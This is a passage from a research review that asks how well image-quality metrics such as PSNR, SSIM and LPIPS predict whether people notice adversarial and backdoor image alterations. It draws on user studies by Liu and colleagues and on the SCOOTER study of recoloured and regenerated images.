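The correlation among noise attacks is the right guide for someone adjusting a noise attack, but it doesn't justify using the metric to compare noise with patches. A weak correlation among patches is poor evidence against a metric, because there are only five patch settings and people detected most of them nearly every time.

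### Finding the visibility threshold

Rank correlation uses only the order of the attacks, so it can't show where people stop noticing an alteration. If every detection rate in the five-attack example fell to a tenth of its value, people would miss most of the alterations, but $\rho$ and $\tau$ would stay the same. A high $\rho$ for PSNR therefore doesn't show how many decibels an attack needs to be stealthy.

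A high $\rho$ also does not show that a metric predicts people's scores accurately. The best metric in the compression study, CVVDP, models the eye's sensitivity to contrast and had a $\rho$ of 0.96. Even after the researchers converted its scores to the human scale, 59% of them differed from the human scores by more than the margin of error. This was a strict test because the human scores were unusually precise.

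*On the accuracy of objective image and video quality models* proposes judging quality metrics by how well they classify. To apply this to stealth, researchers label each image as noticed or unnoticed, for example by whether more than half of the viewers flagged it. They then plot a ROC curve, which shows the share of noticed images the metric rejects against the share of unnoticed images it rejects at every possible threshold. The area under the curve (AUC) is the probability that a randomly chosen noticed image gets a worse score than a randomly chosen unnoticed one. Guessing gives an AUC of 0.5, and perfect separation gives 1.

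In the five-attack example, people usually notice three attacks and usually miss two. PSNR separates the two groups completely, so its AUC is 1. Any threshold between 19.0 and 33.6 dB would separate them, so its value is uncertain by almost 15 dB. Testing more attacks with PSNR values in that range would reduce the uncertainty. Even then, as Mohammadi and colleagues point out, a visibility threshold holds only for viewing conditions like those of the study.

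AUC averages over all possible cutoffs, so anyone who plans to use a particular cutoff also needs its rates of false acceptance and false rejection. Garish images are easy to classify, so adding them to the test raises this kind of AUC, just as it raises $\rho$.

Another version uses pairs of images. *ESIQA* (2024), a study of photographs made for a virtual-reality headset, first tests whether a metric can distinguish pairs that people rate clearly differently from pairs that they rate about the same. It then tests whether the metric picks the image people rated higher, using only the clearly different pairs so that near-ties can't count against the metric.

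Researchers can also show people two altered versions of an image and ask which is closer to the original, as Zhang and colleagues did to train LPIPS. A metric's accuracy is the share of these choices that it matches. For two rankings without ties, the equivalent measure is the share of concordant pairs. In the five-attack example, this is 70% for PSNR, or 100% if only the six clear pairs count. But people don't always agree. For the two photographs that split 30 people 16 to 14, a metric could match at most 53% of the choices.

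### How well people agree with each other

Disagreement among participants limits how closely a metric's ranking can match the human ranking. To estimate this limit, researchers can split the participants into two random groups, rank the attacks by each group's answers and correlate the two rankings.

Liu and colleagues collected separate responses to questionnaires with and without clean examples, and the two resulting rankings had a $\rho$ of 0.97. Two groups doing exactly the same task would probably agree at least as well. The best metric reached only 0.64 against the ranking from one questionnaire and 0.59 against the other, so noise in the answers explains very little of the disagreement between human and metric rankings.

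The ceiling is lower for individual images, because each receives far fewer answers than a whole attack. In SCOOTER, the numbers of participants and images imply an average of about 1.7 ratings per image for NCF and 10.4 for AdvPP. If $r_1$ is the correlation between two people's ratings of the same images, then the average of $k$ ratings has a reliability of

$$R_k = \frac{k\,r_1}{1+(k-1)\,r_1} ,$$

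and even a perfect metric would correlate with that average at only about $\sqrt{R_k}$. With an assumed $r_1$ of 0.3, the ceiling would be about 0.65 for NCF and 0.90 for AdvPP. A metric with a true correlation of 0.5 would then appear to reach only 0.32 for NCF and 0.45 for AdvPP. The per-image correlations in SCOOTER therefore can't be compared directly between attacks without an estimate of each ceiling, which other researchers could calculate from the published ratings.

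## How well do 24 metrics predict what people notice across 20 attacks?

In a 2022 study presented at the security conference ESORICS, Liu and colleagues found that the best similarity metrics rank attacks much as people do when the original image is shown, but match people's rankings considerably less well when it isn't. They also found that detection depends on the type of alteration and on the image altered.

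### The attacks, images and questionnaires

Most of the 20 attacks were originally tested on only some of the standard image collections. Liu and colleagues reran all of them on six: CIFAR-10, ImageNet, the coloured digits of MNIST-M, German traffic signs, house numbers from Google Street View, and computer-generated digits (SYNDIGIT). Ten of the attacks are evasion attacks and ten are backdoors. Three of the backdoors have two versions each, making 23 settings. For each setting and collection, the researchers made 1,000 altered images (138,000 in total) and averaged each metric's scores.

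The 24 metrics include the four pixel norms, four variants of those norms, MSE, PSNR, SSIM, two relatives of SSIM, SAM, LPIPS and FSIM. Four others are perceptual hashes, which reduce each image to a short fingerprint and count the differences between fingerprints. The rest compare the images' frequencies, visual information or colour bands.

Many of these metrics measure nearly the same thing. Most of the less familiar ones had a rank correlation stronger than 0.8 with MSE, PSNR or SSIM. Tajalli and colleagues found similar overlap in 2026, with an average rank correlation of 0.66 to 0.69 among ten image metrics. So several metrics that agree with people don't provide several independent pieces of evidence.

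After the failed trial on Mechanical Turk, Liu and colleagues collected 1,526 responses from computer science students in six weeks. The responses contained 30,369 judgements, split almost equally among three questionnaires of 20 items each. In the first questionnaire, participants compared pairs of images. In the other two, they judged single images, with clean examples in the second and without them in the third.

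Each copy of the second questionnaire used images from a single collection, and the third questionnaire had nearly the same layout. If each copy of the third also used a single collection, participants could have learned what was normal for that collection as they went along. They would then have known more than a true referenceless auditor, which may partly explain why the second and third questionnaires ranked the attacks so similarly.

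### Which alterations people noticed

The table gives average detection rates. Liu and colleagues report only ranges or rounded figures for some types of attack.

| Type of alteration | Settings | Beside the original | With clean examples | Without examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Noise, evasion | 9 | 62.0% | 49.4% | 54–62% |
| Noise, backdoor | 3 | 70–80% | 70–80% | 70–80% |
| Patch, backdoor | 5 | 92.7% | 89.0% | about 90% |
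| Change to the whole image | 6 | 72.9% | about 50% | 53.7% |
| All | 23 | 75.9% | 62.2% | 67.9% |

When people saw an attacked image beside the original, they noticed the attack more than 70% of the time in 17 of the 23 settings, and more than 85% of the time in 11 of them. The clearest exceptions were CW, at 23.3%, and the warping attack WaNet, at 28.5%. Without the original, detection rates fell in every setting except the square patch of a backdoor called TrojanNN, which people caught about 99% of the time either way. Detection rose from the second questionnaire to the third mostly because people were more willing to flag any image.

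The noise backdoors were easier to notice than the noise-based evasion attacks because their noise is stronger. An evasion attack only has to push one image across a trained model's decision boundary, but a backdoor has to leave a pattern that the model can learn. Two of the three noise backdoors had mean MSEs of 113 and 121, while no noise-based evasion attack exceeded 65. The strong noise also undermines clean-label poisoning, in which the labels are correct and an auditor can detect the attack only from the image. Participants readily noticed the clean-label images whether or not they saw clean examples.

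When people could not see the original, detection rates fell most for attacks that change the whole image. The Instagram filter had the largest drop, from 98.6% to between 33% and 39%. Seeing the original helps little with a patch, because a patch already looks out of place in the picture.

### Image size and background

People noticed the same attack more easily in some image collections than in others. In the second questionnaire, they found small patches, blended pictures and warps harder to notice in ImageNet photographs than in the tiny images. Noise was also harder to notice in the photographs, which Liu and colleagues attribute to their busier content. People detected most attacks at high rates in SYNDIGIT, regardless of type, because its images show simple digits on clean backgrounds. Noise is also easy to see on plain surfaces such as a blue sky or a white wall.

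The study can't fully separate the effects of image size and content. ImageNet has both the largest and the busiest pictures, and the researchers shrank them for display but enlarged those from the other collections. Some of ImageNet's advantage may therefore come from how the images appeared on the screen.

These differences hardly affected the metrics' scores. Liu and colleagues found very similar score patterns across all six collections and concluded that the choice of collection was not a significant factor for the metrics. For some metrics, this follows from the formula. MSE and PSNR depend only on the change to a picture, so the same noise gets the same score on any picture.

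SSIM does take the background into account. On flat grey, noise that moves half of the pixels up by 8 levels and the other half down by 8 gives an SSIM of about 0.48. Now add the same noise to a window whose texture has a standard deviation of 40 levels, and assume that the noise is unrelated to the texture. The average brightness stays the same, so only the second factor of SSIM matters:

$$\mathrm{SSIM} = \frac{2 \times 1600 + 58.5}{1600 + 1664 + 58.5} \approx 0.98 .$$

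SSIM can therefore account for texture hiding noise. But one grainy patch of sky is enough to make a viewer suspicious, and the score for a photograph averages that patch with the foliage and everything else in the image. The score for an attack then averages over thousands of photographs.

The similarity across collections may also come partly from how Liu and colleagues plotted the scores. They rescaled the scores to run from 0 to 1, and if they did this separately for each collection, the plot would preserve the pattern among attacks but hide differences in level between collections. Image size should strongly affect some metrics. For example, if a 4 by 4 pixel patch alters its pixels by the same amount in both images, PSNR is about 17 dB higher for a 224 by 224 image than for a 32 by 32 one.

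### When the auditor can see the original

The following table gives the Spearman correlation between each metric's average score for an attack and the attack's detection rate, with signs set so that a positive number always means agreement with people. The clipped $\ell_1$ norm adds up the changes but limits how much any single value can contribute.

| Metric | All attacks, beside the original | All attacks, with clean examples | All attacks, without examples | Noise only, with clean examples | Noise only, without examples |
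|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PSNR | 0.82 | 0.59 | 0.48 | 0.80 | 0.75 |
| SAM | 0.82 | 0.63 | 0.55 | 0.79 | 0.73 |
| $\ell_2$ | 0.80 | 0.57 | 0.45 | 0.75 | 0.70 |
| MSE | 0.79 | 0.55 | 0.42 | 0.72 | 0.66 |
| LPIPS | 0.78 | 0.64 | 0.59 | 0.81 | 0.75 |
| SSIM | 0.77 | 0.58 | 0.50 | 0.77 | 0.70 |
| $\ell_\infty$ | 0.68 | 0.54 | 0.38 | 0.05 | 0.04 |
| $\ell_1$ | 0.49 | 0.22 | 0.14 | 0.78 | 0.71 |
| FSIM | 0.27 | 0.03 | 0.10 | 0.78 | 0.75 |
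| Clipped $\ell_1$ | 0.04 | −0.21 | −0.24 | 0.84 | 0.79 |
| $\ell_0$ | −0.16 | −0.35 | −0.30 | 0.74 | 0.60 |

When people saw the altered images beside the originals, 11 of the 24 metrics scored above 0.7, which Liu and colleagues call strong. The top scores are too close to identify the best metric.

The better metrics differ from the worse ones largely in how they score patches. Ten of the 11 better metrics give the small square of BadNets a worse score than FGSM's noise, which matches the higher detection rates for patches as a group. Nine of the other 13 do the opposite. The $\ell_1$ norm, for example, averages 2.0 levels per value for the square and 7.6 for the noise, because the square leaves most of the picture unchanged. MSE squares the changes before averaging them, which gives 333 for the square and 59 for the noise.

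Clipping makes the problem worse. Judging by the averages, the clipped $\ell_1$ norm seems to cap each change at about 10 levels, which removes most of the contrast that makes a patch conspicuous. The BadNets square then scores only 0.15, about a fiftieth of the score for FGSM's noise.

### When the original is missing

When participants did not see the original image, no metric's correlation with detection reached 0.7. LPIPS was the best in both questionnaires, at 0.64 with clean examples and 0.59 without them. The correlations weakened from the first questionnaire to the second for 22 of the 24 metrics. For the other two, $\ell_0$ and the clipped $\ell_1$ norm, they became stronger in the wrong direction, with larger changes associated with less detection. The direction is consistent across the 22 metrics, but the metrics overlap, so these results are not independent confirmations.

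The reason is that all 24 metrics compare the altered image with its original. People made the same comparison in the first questionnaire, but in the other two they judged whether the picture looked normal. Every untouched MNIST-M image gets a perfect score on the metrics, but people who had no clean examples to refer to flagged almost half of them.

A single attack can do a lot of damage to the correlation. PSNR ranks the Instagram filter last of the 23 settings, which fits the first questionnaire well. Suppose that the filter was the fifth-stealthiest setting in the second questionnaire, which is plausible for a detection rate between 33% and 39%. The two ranks would then differ by 18, and this alone would lower Spearman's $\rho$ by

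$$\frac{6 \times 18^2}{23 \times (23^2 - 1)} \approx 0.16 .$$

PSNR's correlation fell from 0.82 to 0.59, so the filter could account for more than half of the drop. To fix this, a metric would have to take into account what ordinary pictures look like. A better formula for distance to the original wouldn't fix it, because the filtered image really is far from its original.

Noise attacks don't have this problem. Added grain makes an image less like both its original and a normal photograph, so the distance that the metrics measure rises with the flaw that people see. Among the 12 noise settings, several metrics reached correlations of about 0.8 even though participants couldn't see the originals. The clipped $\ell_1$ norm, which was useless across all attacks, had the highest correlation of all with clean examples.

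The exception is $\ell_\infty$, the norm that most of these attacks limit, which had almost no correlation with detection among noise attacks. This is partly because attacks with the same limit have nearly the same $\ell_\infty$, so the metric barely distinguishes them. CW had a slightly higher average $\ell_\infty$ than FGSM, although its other scores were much better. Tightening the limit may still make attacks harder to notice, but the limit alone doesn't determine how visible an attack will be.

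A later survey supports this. In *How stealthy is stealthy?*, Panebianco, D'Onghia and colleagues (2025) asked 127 people to rate how altered single images looked. The survey used four noise attacks with the same $\ell_\infty$ limit of about 13 levels. The share of ratings that were "not altered" or "slightly visible" was 82% for one attack and 9% for another.

Liu and colleagues report weak correlations within the other types of attack but give no figures. These correlations are weak evidence against the metrics because each type has so few settings. Even a correlation of 0.8 among the six whole-image settings would not be statistically significant. The Instagram filter is better evidence that the metrics mislead for whole-image changes, because the cause of that error is known.

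### Can metrics stand in for people when the attack is noise?

Liu and colleagues call user studies the "golden standard" for testing stealth. They would let metrics replace user studies only for noise attacks, where a good score should also mean an extremely small change.

The preference for user studies is justified, since stealth is a claim about what people notice. But restricting the metrics to noise is stricter than the study's results require for the informed auditor, who sees the original beside the attacked image. In that setting, PSNR and SAM ranked attacks of all types with a correlation of 0.82 with people's judgments. That is good enough for a first comparison of how visible the changes are, but not for judging whether the images look normal.

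The conclusion about noise is somewhat too strong. A correlation of 0.81 over 12 settings has an approximate 95% confidence interval from 0.44 to 0.94. The settings also range widely, from CW with a mean PSNR of 44 dB to a backdoor with 27 dB, which raises the correlation. Six of the nine evasion attacks lie between 30 and 33 dB. An author comparing a new attack with these needs a metric that can rank attacks with such similar scores, and the study doesn't show whether any metric can do this.

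The correlations also don't provide a cutoff below which changes go unnoticed. Liu and colleagues advise that an $\ell_\infty$ limit of 8 levels, or an average change of 5 to 8 levels per value, is too strong to go unnoticed. Six of the nine noise-based evasion attacks have an average change in that range. CW averages only 1.2 levels, yet people noticed it in almost a quarter of the pairs, so a safe average would have to be well below 5.

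Researchers nevertheless use cutoffs, and some are far too lenient. *Removing the Trigger, Not the Backdoor* (2026) describes an LPIPS above 0.5 as generally perceptible to people. The highest average LPIPS in the 20-attack study was 0.122, for a watermark that people noticed 98.7% of the time beside the original. A cutoff of 0.5 would class the average image from all 23 settings as imperceptible. LPIPS scores vary with the underlying network and the image size, so the two papers' scores may not be exactly comparable, but their scales would have to differ greatly for the cutoff to make sense.

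### How far the results carry over

The detection rates are less likely to hold elsewhere than the rankings. All the participants were computer science students, and Panebianco and colleagues found that respondents who had never heard of adversarial examples rated all images, including untouched ones, as more altered than other respondents did. But their respondents ranked the attacks in the same order whether or not they had a scientific background. This makes the student sample somewhat less of a concern for the rankings, although Panebianco and colleagues recruited through a student mailing list and social media and think most of their respondents were under 30.

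Instructions can change the rates even more. *WaNet* (2021), which introduced the warping attack, reports a test in which participants first learned how the attack works and what its traces look like, then judged 25 warped traffic signs mixed with the 25 originals. The warped images fooled them 38.6% of the time, so they caught about 61%. Participants in the second and third questionnaires of Liu and colleagues caught only 17.8% and 32.6% for the same attack. The overall error rate in the *WaNet* test was 28%, which implies that participants misjudged only about 17% of the untouched signs, so they weren't simply flagging more images. The collections and the number of participants differ, but an auditor who knows what to look for is probably much harder to fool than the average student in the 20-attack study.

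Whether people notice an attack also depends on its strength. In the bird study from *Salient Information Preserving Adversarial Training Improves Clean and Robust Accuracy*, participants noticed most changes at 8 levels, the default limit of Liu and colleagues, but almost always missed changes of up to 1 level, the faintest tested. The 20-attack study therefore shows that people notice these attacks at the strengths researchers commonly use. Weaker versions might escape notice, but they would fool the model less often.

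The average detection rates also mostly reflect small images, since five of the six collections consist of tiny pictures that participants saw enlarged. For many of the attacks, detection rates are probably lower on full-size photographs. Liu and colleagues correlated averages for whole attacks, so their results don't show whether a metric would pick out the suspicious photographs within one attack.

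Newer attacks may be stealthier than those tested in 2022. The clean-label attacks in the 20-attack study were easy to notice, but participants in Xiang and colleagues' study picked out a newer one no more often than chance. Tajalli and colleagues measured several other backdoors missing from the 20-attack study, but didn't ask people about them. Liu and colleagues tested only six settings of attacks that change the whole image. None of these regenerates the image with a diffusion model, unlike three of the attacks Fazlija and colleagues tested.

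## Do metrics predict how real recoloured and regenerated images look?

An unrestricted adversarial image is made without a limit on how far the pixels may change. *Constructing Unrestricted Adversarial Examples with Generative Models* (2018) proposed the idea for images that a generative model produces from scratch. Many later attacks recolour an existing photograph or regenerate it with a diffusion model.

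Pixel norms don't reliably predict how natural recoloured and regenerated images look. If a beige wall has red, green and blue values of 200, 180 and 160, swapping red and blue turns it a pale blue-grey. Both values change by 40 levels, five times the usual limit of 8, but the wall can still look natural because blue-grey walls are common. The same swap on an equally large patch of skin of the same colour produces identical pixel norms but makes the person look ill. *ColorFool* (2019) presents an attack that exploits this difference by recolouring areas that look natural in many colours.

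Attacks that regenerate a photograph usually work on its latent representation, a compressed description that a generator can turn back into pixels. The attacker adjusts this description until the rebuilt picture misleads the classifier. Some of these attacks, including ACA in the SCOOTER study, limit the size of the adjustment. But even a small adjustment can redraw a whole background, so the limit doesn't restrict how much the pixels change.

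### SCOOTER's definition

Fazlija and colleagues found existing descriptions of unrestricted images too loose and wrote a stricter definition. It starts from a photograph that has one correct label and that the classifier labels correctly. The photograph is then altered in a way that isn't defined by a pixel norm. People must still give the altered image the same label, while the classifier must give it a wrong one. People must also rate the altered images, on average, as real as the source images, within a chosen tolerance. A recoloured photograph that fools a classifier but looks edited therefore doesn't meet the definition. Pictures generated from scratch don't meet it either, because they have no original.

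The study tests the requirement that images look real, but it didn't ask participants to name the objects, so it can't confirm that people would keep the original labels. This matters most for ACA, which often draws the main object abstractly.

### How real the images looked

Each of the 346 participants rated 50 untouched photographs and 50 images from one attack, from −2 ("definitely modified") to 2 ("definitely real"). All the attacks targeted the same classifier, a ResNet-50 trained to resist pixel changes of up to 4 levels. Each attack was run on all 2,966 photographs, and participants saw only the altered images that had fooled the classifier.

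SemanticAdv shifts the hue and saturation of the whole picture. cAdv recolours parts of the picture with a colourisation network, and NCF recolours each region with colours that are realistic for that kind of object. Among the attacks that regenerate the image, DiffAttack mostly changes edges in the background, AdvPP sharpens edges and deforms background details, and ACA produces what is practically a new picture.

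| Attack | Type | Photographs that fooled the classifier | Mean rating, altered | Mean rating, untouched | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AdvPP | regenerated | 8.1% | −0.52 | 0.59 | 1.11 |
| ACA | regenerated | 42.8% | −1.16 | 0.72 | 1.87 |
| SemanticAdv | recoloured | 14.2% | −1.06 | 0.92 | 1.98 |
| DiffAttack | regenerated | 45.2% | −1.39 | 1.00 | 2.39 |
| cAdv | recoloured | 30.8% | −1.67 | 0.92 | 2.59 |
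| NCF | recoloured | 92.2% | −1.69 | 1.03 | 2.72 |

(The gaps come from the unrounded ratings.)

All six attacks and GA-DMI-FSA, the attack in the seventh experiment, failed the equivalence test, which had a margin of 0.2. GA-DMI-FSA prepares its images on a group of other classifiers, without access to the target, and looks for the smallest change that works. Its images averaged −0.52, compared with 0.49 for untouched photographs, but only 3.6% of its attempts fooled the target.

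The size of the gaps is better evidence than the failed tests that altered images look less real, though Fazlija and colleagues treat the failed tests as significant evidence of this. Even AdvPP's gap is more than five times the margin. Its published p-values imply a standard error of at most about 0.13, so the gap is about seven standard errors above the margin. The result for GA-DMI-FSA is less precise, but its p-value in the test against large gaps is 0.99985, so a test in the opposite direction would give about 0.00015.

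These are averages, and individual images can still escape detection. Across the six experiments, the ratings had a standard deviation of about 1.2 points. If AdvPP's ratings had the same spread and followed bell curves, a randomly chosen untouched photograph would be rated higher than a randomly chosen AdvPP image roughly three times in four. An auditor would do clearly better than chance but make many mistakes. Fazlija and colleagues conclude that people can "easily distinguish" such images from authentic ones, but this fits NCF and cAdv much better than AdvPP.

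More elaborate attacks didn't consistently produce more realistic images. SemanticAdv is the simplest of the six, yet its altered images have the second-best rating. ACA ranks above it when attacks are compared by the gap between ratings for untouched and altered images, because people who saw ACA's images also trusted the untouched photographs less. The gap is a better measure of stealth because it accounts for this general suspicion. NCF ranks last on both measures, although it was designed to choose realistic colours.

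### An aesthetic score for recoloured images

*Natural Color Fool* (2022), the paper that introduced NCF, had concluded that the attack doesn't destroy perceptual quality. It measured quality with NIMA, a neural network that scores a picture without the original. One version of NIMA predicts how attractive people would find a picture, and its average scores for NCF's images and for clean images differed by only 0.097.

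NIMA rates how attractive an image is, whereas an auditor checks whether it has been altered. A photograph can be both attractive and obviously edited, as many filtered holiday pictures are. *ColorFool* reports that its adversarial images get NIMA scores equal to or higher than those of clean images. Higher scores can't mean that the altered images look less edited than the clean ones, but they could easily mean that the new colours are pleasing.

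The two NCF results come from different images, made to fool different classifiers, so they don't directly contradict each other. Running NIMA on SCOOTER's images would show how much of the disagreement comes from the metric.

### Scores for whole sets of images

Fazlija and colleagues did run other metrics on their own images. They used DINOv2, a network that converts each picture into a list of features, and compared the features of each attack's images with those of untouched photographs. The Fréchet, kernel and sliced Wasserstein distances measure how far apart the two sets lie. Four other metrics look at neighbouring images:

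- precision is the share of altered images that lie close to untouched ones
- recall is the share of untouched images that lie close to altered ones
- density counts how many untouched images have a given altered image in their neighbourhood
- coverage is the share of untouched images with at least one altered image in their neighbourhood

They then combined the metrics into a Borda score, which adds up the points each attack gets for its rank on every metric. In an earlier version of their paper, which combined the seven metrics above, NCF, the attack that people found least real, came first with 29 of 35 possible points, and cAdv came second with 18. The rank correlations below, calculated from that version, compare each metric's ranking of the attacks with the ranking from human ratings, and a positive number means agreement.

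| Metric | Attack it ranks best | Spearman's $\rho$ with human ratings |
|---|---|---|
| Fréchet distance | NCF | −1.00 |
| Precision | NCF | −0.83 |
| Coverage | NCF | −0.71 |
| Recall | NCF | −0.54 |
| Density | DiffAttack | 0.03 |
| Sliced Wasserstein distance | SemanticAdv | 0.14 |
| Kernel distance | SemanticAdv | 0.43 |
| Combined score | NCF | −0.83 |

The current version combines eight metrics and still ranks NCF first, but it correlates less strongly with the human ratings, at about −0.55. Ranking the attacks by gap gives a correlation of about −0.75, compared with −0.94 for the earlier seven metrics.

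Fazlija and colleagues call the metric ranking "almost the direct opposite" of the human one. That fits correlations of −0.83 and −0.94 but is too strong for −0.55. With six attacks, a correlation must reach about 0.89 in absolute value to be significant at the 5% level, so −0.55 could easily arise by chance. Firmer evidence against the combined score is that it ranks NCF, the least convincing attack, first. A high score therefore can't establish that an attack's images look real, even if the other five attacks are ranked correctly.

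The seven metrics also give conflicting rankings. The Fréchet distance exactly reverses the human order, while the kernel distance somewhat matches it. Adding up the metrics' points hides these differences, and a different selection of metrics could have produced a different overall ranking.

### Why the set scores mislead

Part of the reversal may come from the number of images. NCF succeeded on about 2,735 photographs and AdvPP on 241. The Fréchet distance tends to be too high for small sets because it requires estimating how every pair of features varies together. DINOv2 describes a picture with at least 384 features, and 241 pictures are too few to estimate all those relationships. The attacks' ranking by number of images has a rank correlation of 0.83 with their ranking by Fréchet distance. Attacks may therefore score better on this metric because they fool the classifier more often.

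Comparing random samples of equal size would remove most of this distortion. Comparing only photographs that every attack had altered successfully would be better still, because the sets would then show the same subjects. There might be few such photographs, though, and there could be no more than the 241 in AdvPP's set.

The metrics also measure properties that an auditor doesn't judge. Recall and coverage depend on whether a set contains the same variety of pictures as the real one. An attack that recolours nearly every photograph keeps that variety, even if each picture looks edited. DINOv2 probably also makes the metrics less sensitive to recolouring. Its training encourages similar features for differently coloured views of the same picture, so a dog with an unnatural red tint may have features close to those of the original photograph.

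Researchers have found similar mismatches outside adversarial attacks. *Benchmarking the Alignment of Data-Quality Metrics, Human Judgment and Land-Cover Segmentation Performance* (2026) compared automated scores with human judgements of satellite and aerial imagery. Fréchet-type distances, LPIPS, SSIM and PSNR all responded to severe damage such as strong noise, but people didn't reliably find images with better scores more realistic.

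Scores that need no comparison set can also miss the effects of regeneration. *Do Underwater Image Quality Metrics Agree with Human Perception?* (2026) examined four chains in which image generators repeatedly reproduced or enhanced underwater photographs. Every chain visibly changed the pictures, but only five of 73 quality scores detected the drift in all four. According to the paper, a visible change doesn't necessarily look worse to people, and some of the changes were colour corrections that the generator had been asked to make. The difficulty for an auditor is that a picture can be clean and pleasant but still differ from the photograph it replaced.

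### Scores for single images

A metric that fails to rank whole attacks might still identify the least convincing images from one attack. Fazlija and colleagues tested this with 15 full-reference metrics, including PSNR, SSIM, LPIPS and TOPIQ. They compared each metric's score for each altered image with the image's average human rating.

| Attack | Approximate ratings per image | TOPIQ's $\rho$ | Best metric and its $\rho$ | Worst metric and its $\rho$ |
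|---|---|---|---|---|
| SemanticAdv | 8.8 | 0.459 | TOPIQ, 0.459 | SSIM, 0.071 |
| DiffAttack | 2.2 | 0.267 | TOPIQ, 0.267 | CW-SSIM, 0.005 |
| ACA | 2.3 | 0.135 | TOPIQ, 0.135 | CW-SSIM, 0.039 |
| NCF | 1.7 | 0.127 | PSNR, 0.149 | WaDIQaM, 0.029 |
| AdvPP | 10.4 | 0.097 | TOPIQ, 0.097 | CW-SSIM, −0.156 |
| cAdv | 3.4 | −0.057 | PieAPP, 0.169 | VIF, −0.087 |

TOPIQ was the most consistent metric, but its correlation was moderate for only one attack and below 0.14 for four. The correlations in the column of best metrics are slightly inflated, because picking the highest of 15 favours results that are high by chance.

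Noise in the human averages explains some of these low numbers, especially for NCF, but how much depends on how well people agree. In *MCIQA-2K* (2026), 16 people rated the naturalness of colourised pictures beside the greyscale versions, and their agreement was 0.816 on Krippendorff's alpha, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance. If two SCOOTER participants agreed that well, a perfect metric could reach a correlation of about 0.94 even with 1.7 ratings per image. If their agreement were 0.3, the limit would be about 0.65.

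Raters probably agreed less in SCOOTER than in *MCIQA-2K*, where they had precise definitions of the flaws to look for. Agreement also tends to be higher when images vary widely in quality, and NCF's images vary little in how real they look to people. Their average rating is −1.69 on a scale that ends at −2, so most must be rated close to the bottom, which leaves only small differences in realism for a metric to detect.

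Neither explanation works for AdvPP. Its images received about ten ratings each, and the average rating is near the middle of the scale, leaving plenty of room for differences. TOPIQ's correlation was still only 0.097, with an approximate 95% interval from −0.03 to 0.22. This is the strongest evidence in the table that the metrics don't capture what people respond to. Of the six main attacks, AdvPP also came closest to looking real.

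A likely reason, as with the 24 metrics of Liu and colleagues, is that all 15 metrics measure how far an image departs from an original that the participants did not have for comparison. A background deformed by AdvPP may differ greatly from the original and still look fine, or differ only slightly and contain a physically impossible railing. With SemanticAdv, a larger shift in hue and saturation usually makes the picture both less like the original and less natural in colour, which may be why TOPIQ did best on that attack. SSIM did worst on it, which fits the metric's emphasis on structure, since recolouring leaves most edges and textures in place.

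### Success against classifiers

An attack's success against classifiers is no better a guide to how real its images look. The averages reported by Fazlija and colleagues suggest an inverse relationship, although they describe the two as uncorrelated. NCF fooled the target classifier with 92.2% of the photographs and had the lowest human rating, while AdvPP and GA-DMI-FSA rarely fooled it and had the highest ratings. Across all seven attacks, the rank correlation between success and human rating is about −0.9, which is significant even with so few attacks.

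Some of this may be a selection effect. Participants saw only successful images, which for AdvPP and GA-DMI-FSA came from the few photographs on which the classifier was easiest to fool. To succeed more often, these attacks might have to alter the harder photographs more heavily, which could make the images look worse. The study also ran each attack at only one setting, so it doesn't show how realness changes with attack strength.

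The relationship almost disappears within each attack, where the correlation between an image's human rating and the number of ordinary classifiers it fooled, out of four, ranged from −0.16 for DiffAttack to 0.08 for cAdv. The test was weak for SemanticAdv because 92% of its rated images fooled none of the four. ACA's images varied much more in how many classifiers they fooled, but their correlation was still only −0.07.

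The same test checked whether the attacks worked only on the resistant model they targeted. ACA's images reduced the accuracy of an ordinary ResNet-50 from 98.9% to 26.6%, and NCF's reduced it to 65.6%, so these alterations also mislead other models. The test doesn't show how the images would have looked if the attacker had targeted an ordinary classifier instead.

### Evidence from other studies

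No later study appears to have repeated SCOOTER or disputed its results, and papers continue to call regenerated images stealthy. Wang (2026), in *Decision Only Adversarial Editing with Diffusion Models*, describes diffusion-based attacks as highly stealthy. *DiffAttack* (2026), whose attack on face recognition shares its name with the one in SCOOTER, calls its images "visually indistinguishable" on the basis of three metrics. Its SSIM was the best in the comparison, at 0.961 against 0.805 for the rival attack Adv-Diffusion, but its Fréchet distance was worse, at 27.58 against 22.58, so these two metrics rank the attacks' image quality in opposite order.

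The closest independent check is a small study in *Latent Transfer Attack* (2026), in which eight people judged whether single images were original or modified. They called 91.5% of the clean images original, compared with 57.0% of the images from the same DiffAttack that SCOOTER covers. These two rates give a $d'$ of about 1.2, so people could tell altered from clean images fairly well. The attack looks more successful if the 57.0% is compared with the 50% that the paper gives as the chance level instead of with the rate for clean images.

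The paper's own attack also works through a generator's latent space, but people called only 19.0% of its images original, about the same as the 19.2% for GI-FGSM, which adds noise to the pixels. Using a generator therefore doesn't by itself make an attack stealthy.

DiffAttack still did better there than its SCOOTER rating of −1.39 would suggest. The participants saw it among three much more conspicuous attacks, which may have made its images seem harmless by comparison. The target model may matter even more, since fooling SCOOTER's resistant classifier probably took larger changes. SCOOTER's ratings therefore describe attacks on a well-defended model, as judged by a fairly young group of online participants. Fazlija and colleagues estimate that new ratings for six attacks on another target would cost about $1,750, plus the computing time to make the images.

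Metrics did slightly better on changes to lighting. In *Transferable Attack against Face Swapping in an Extended Space* (2026), 72 people rated visible flaws in original photographs and in images from three attacks meant to disrupt face-swapping software, seeing each image for two seconds. CLIP-IQA, a network that scores single images, ranked the attacks in the same order as the participants did, but a random order of three attacks would match one time in six. Total variation, a simple measure of how much neighbouring pixels differ, did not match the participants' order.

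Regenerated images can look almost untouched when they don't have to fool an already trained classifier. *DiffUE* (2026) uses a diffusion model to alter training images so that other models can't learn useful patterns from them. In a test with 56 photographers, digital artists and content creators, the altered images scored 4.65 out of 5 for naturalness, compared with 4.90 for clean images and between 2.91 and 3.76 for three older methods. Participants considered 98.5% of the altered images and 98.5% of the clean ones usable. *DiffUE* reports no equivalence test, and its scale has different labels from SCOOTER's, but both scales span four points, and the difference of 0.25 would be just outside SCOOTER's margin.

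## Can a metric or a vision-language model replace the human study?

A human study can take weeks, costs money and may fail outright, as the Mechanical Turk trial of Liu and colleagues did. A similarity metric can score every image that an attack produces, so researchers can use it to compare 500 settings of an attack, too many to recruit a group of participants for each. Other researchers can also reproduce the scores exactly, while a new group of participants will always answer a little differently.

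These advantages matter only if the scores match what people notice. Liu and colleagues found a fairly good match for noise attacks, and two studies with other images found a closer match.

### Two studies that favour metrics

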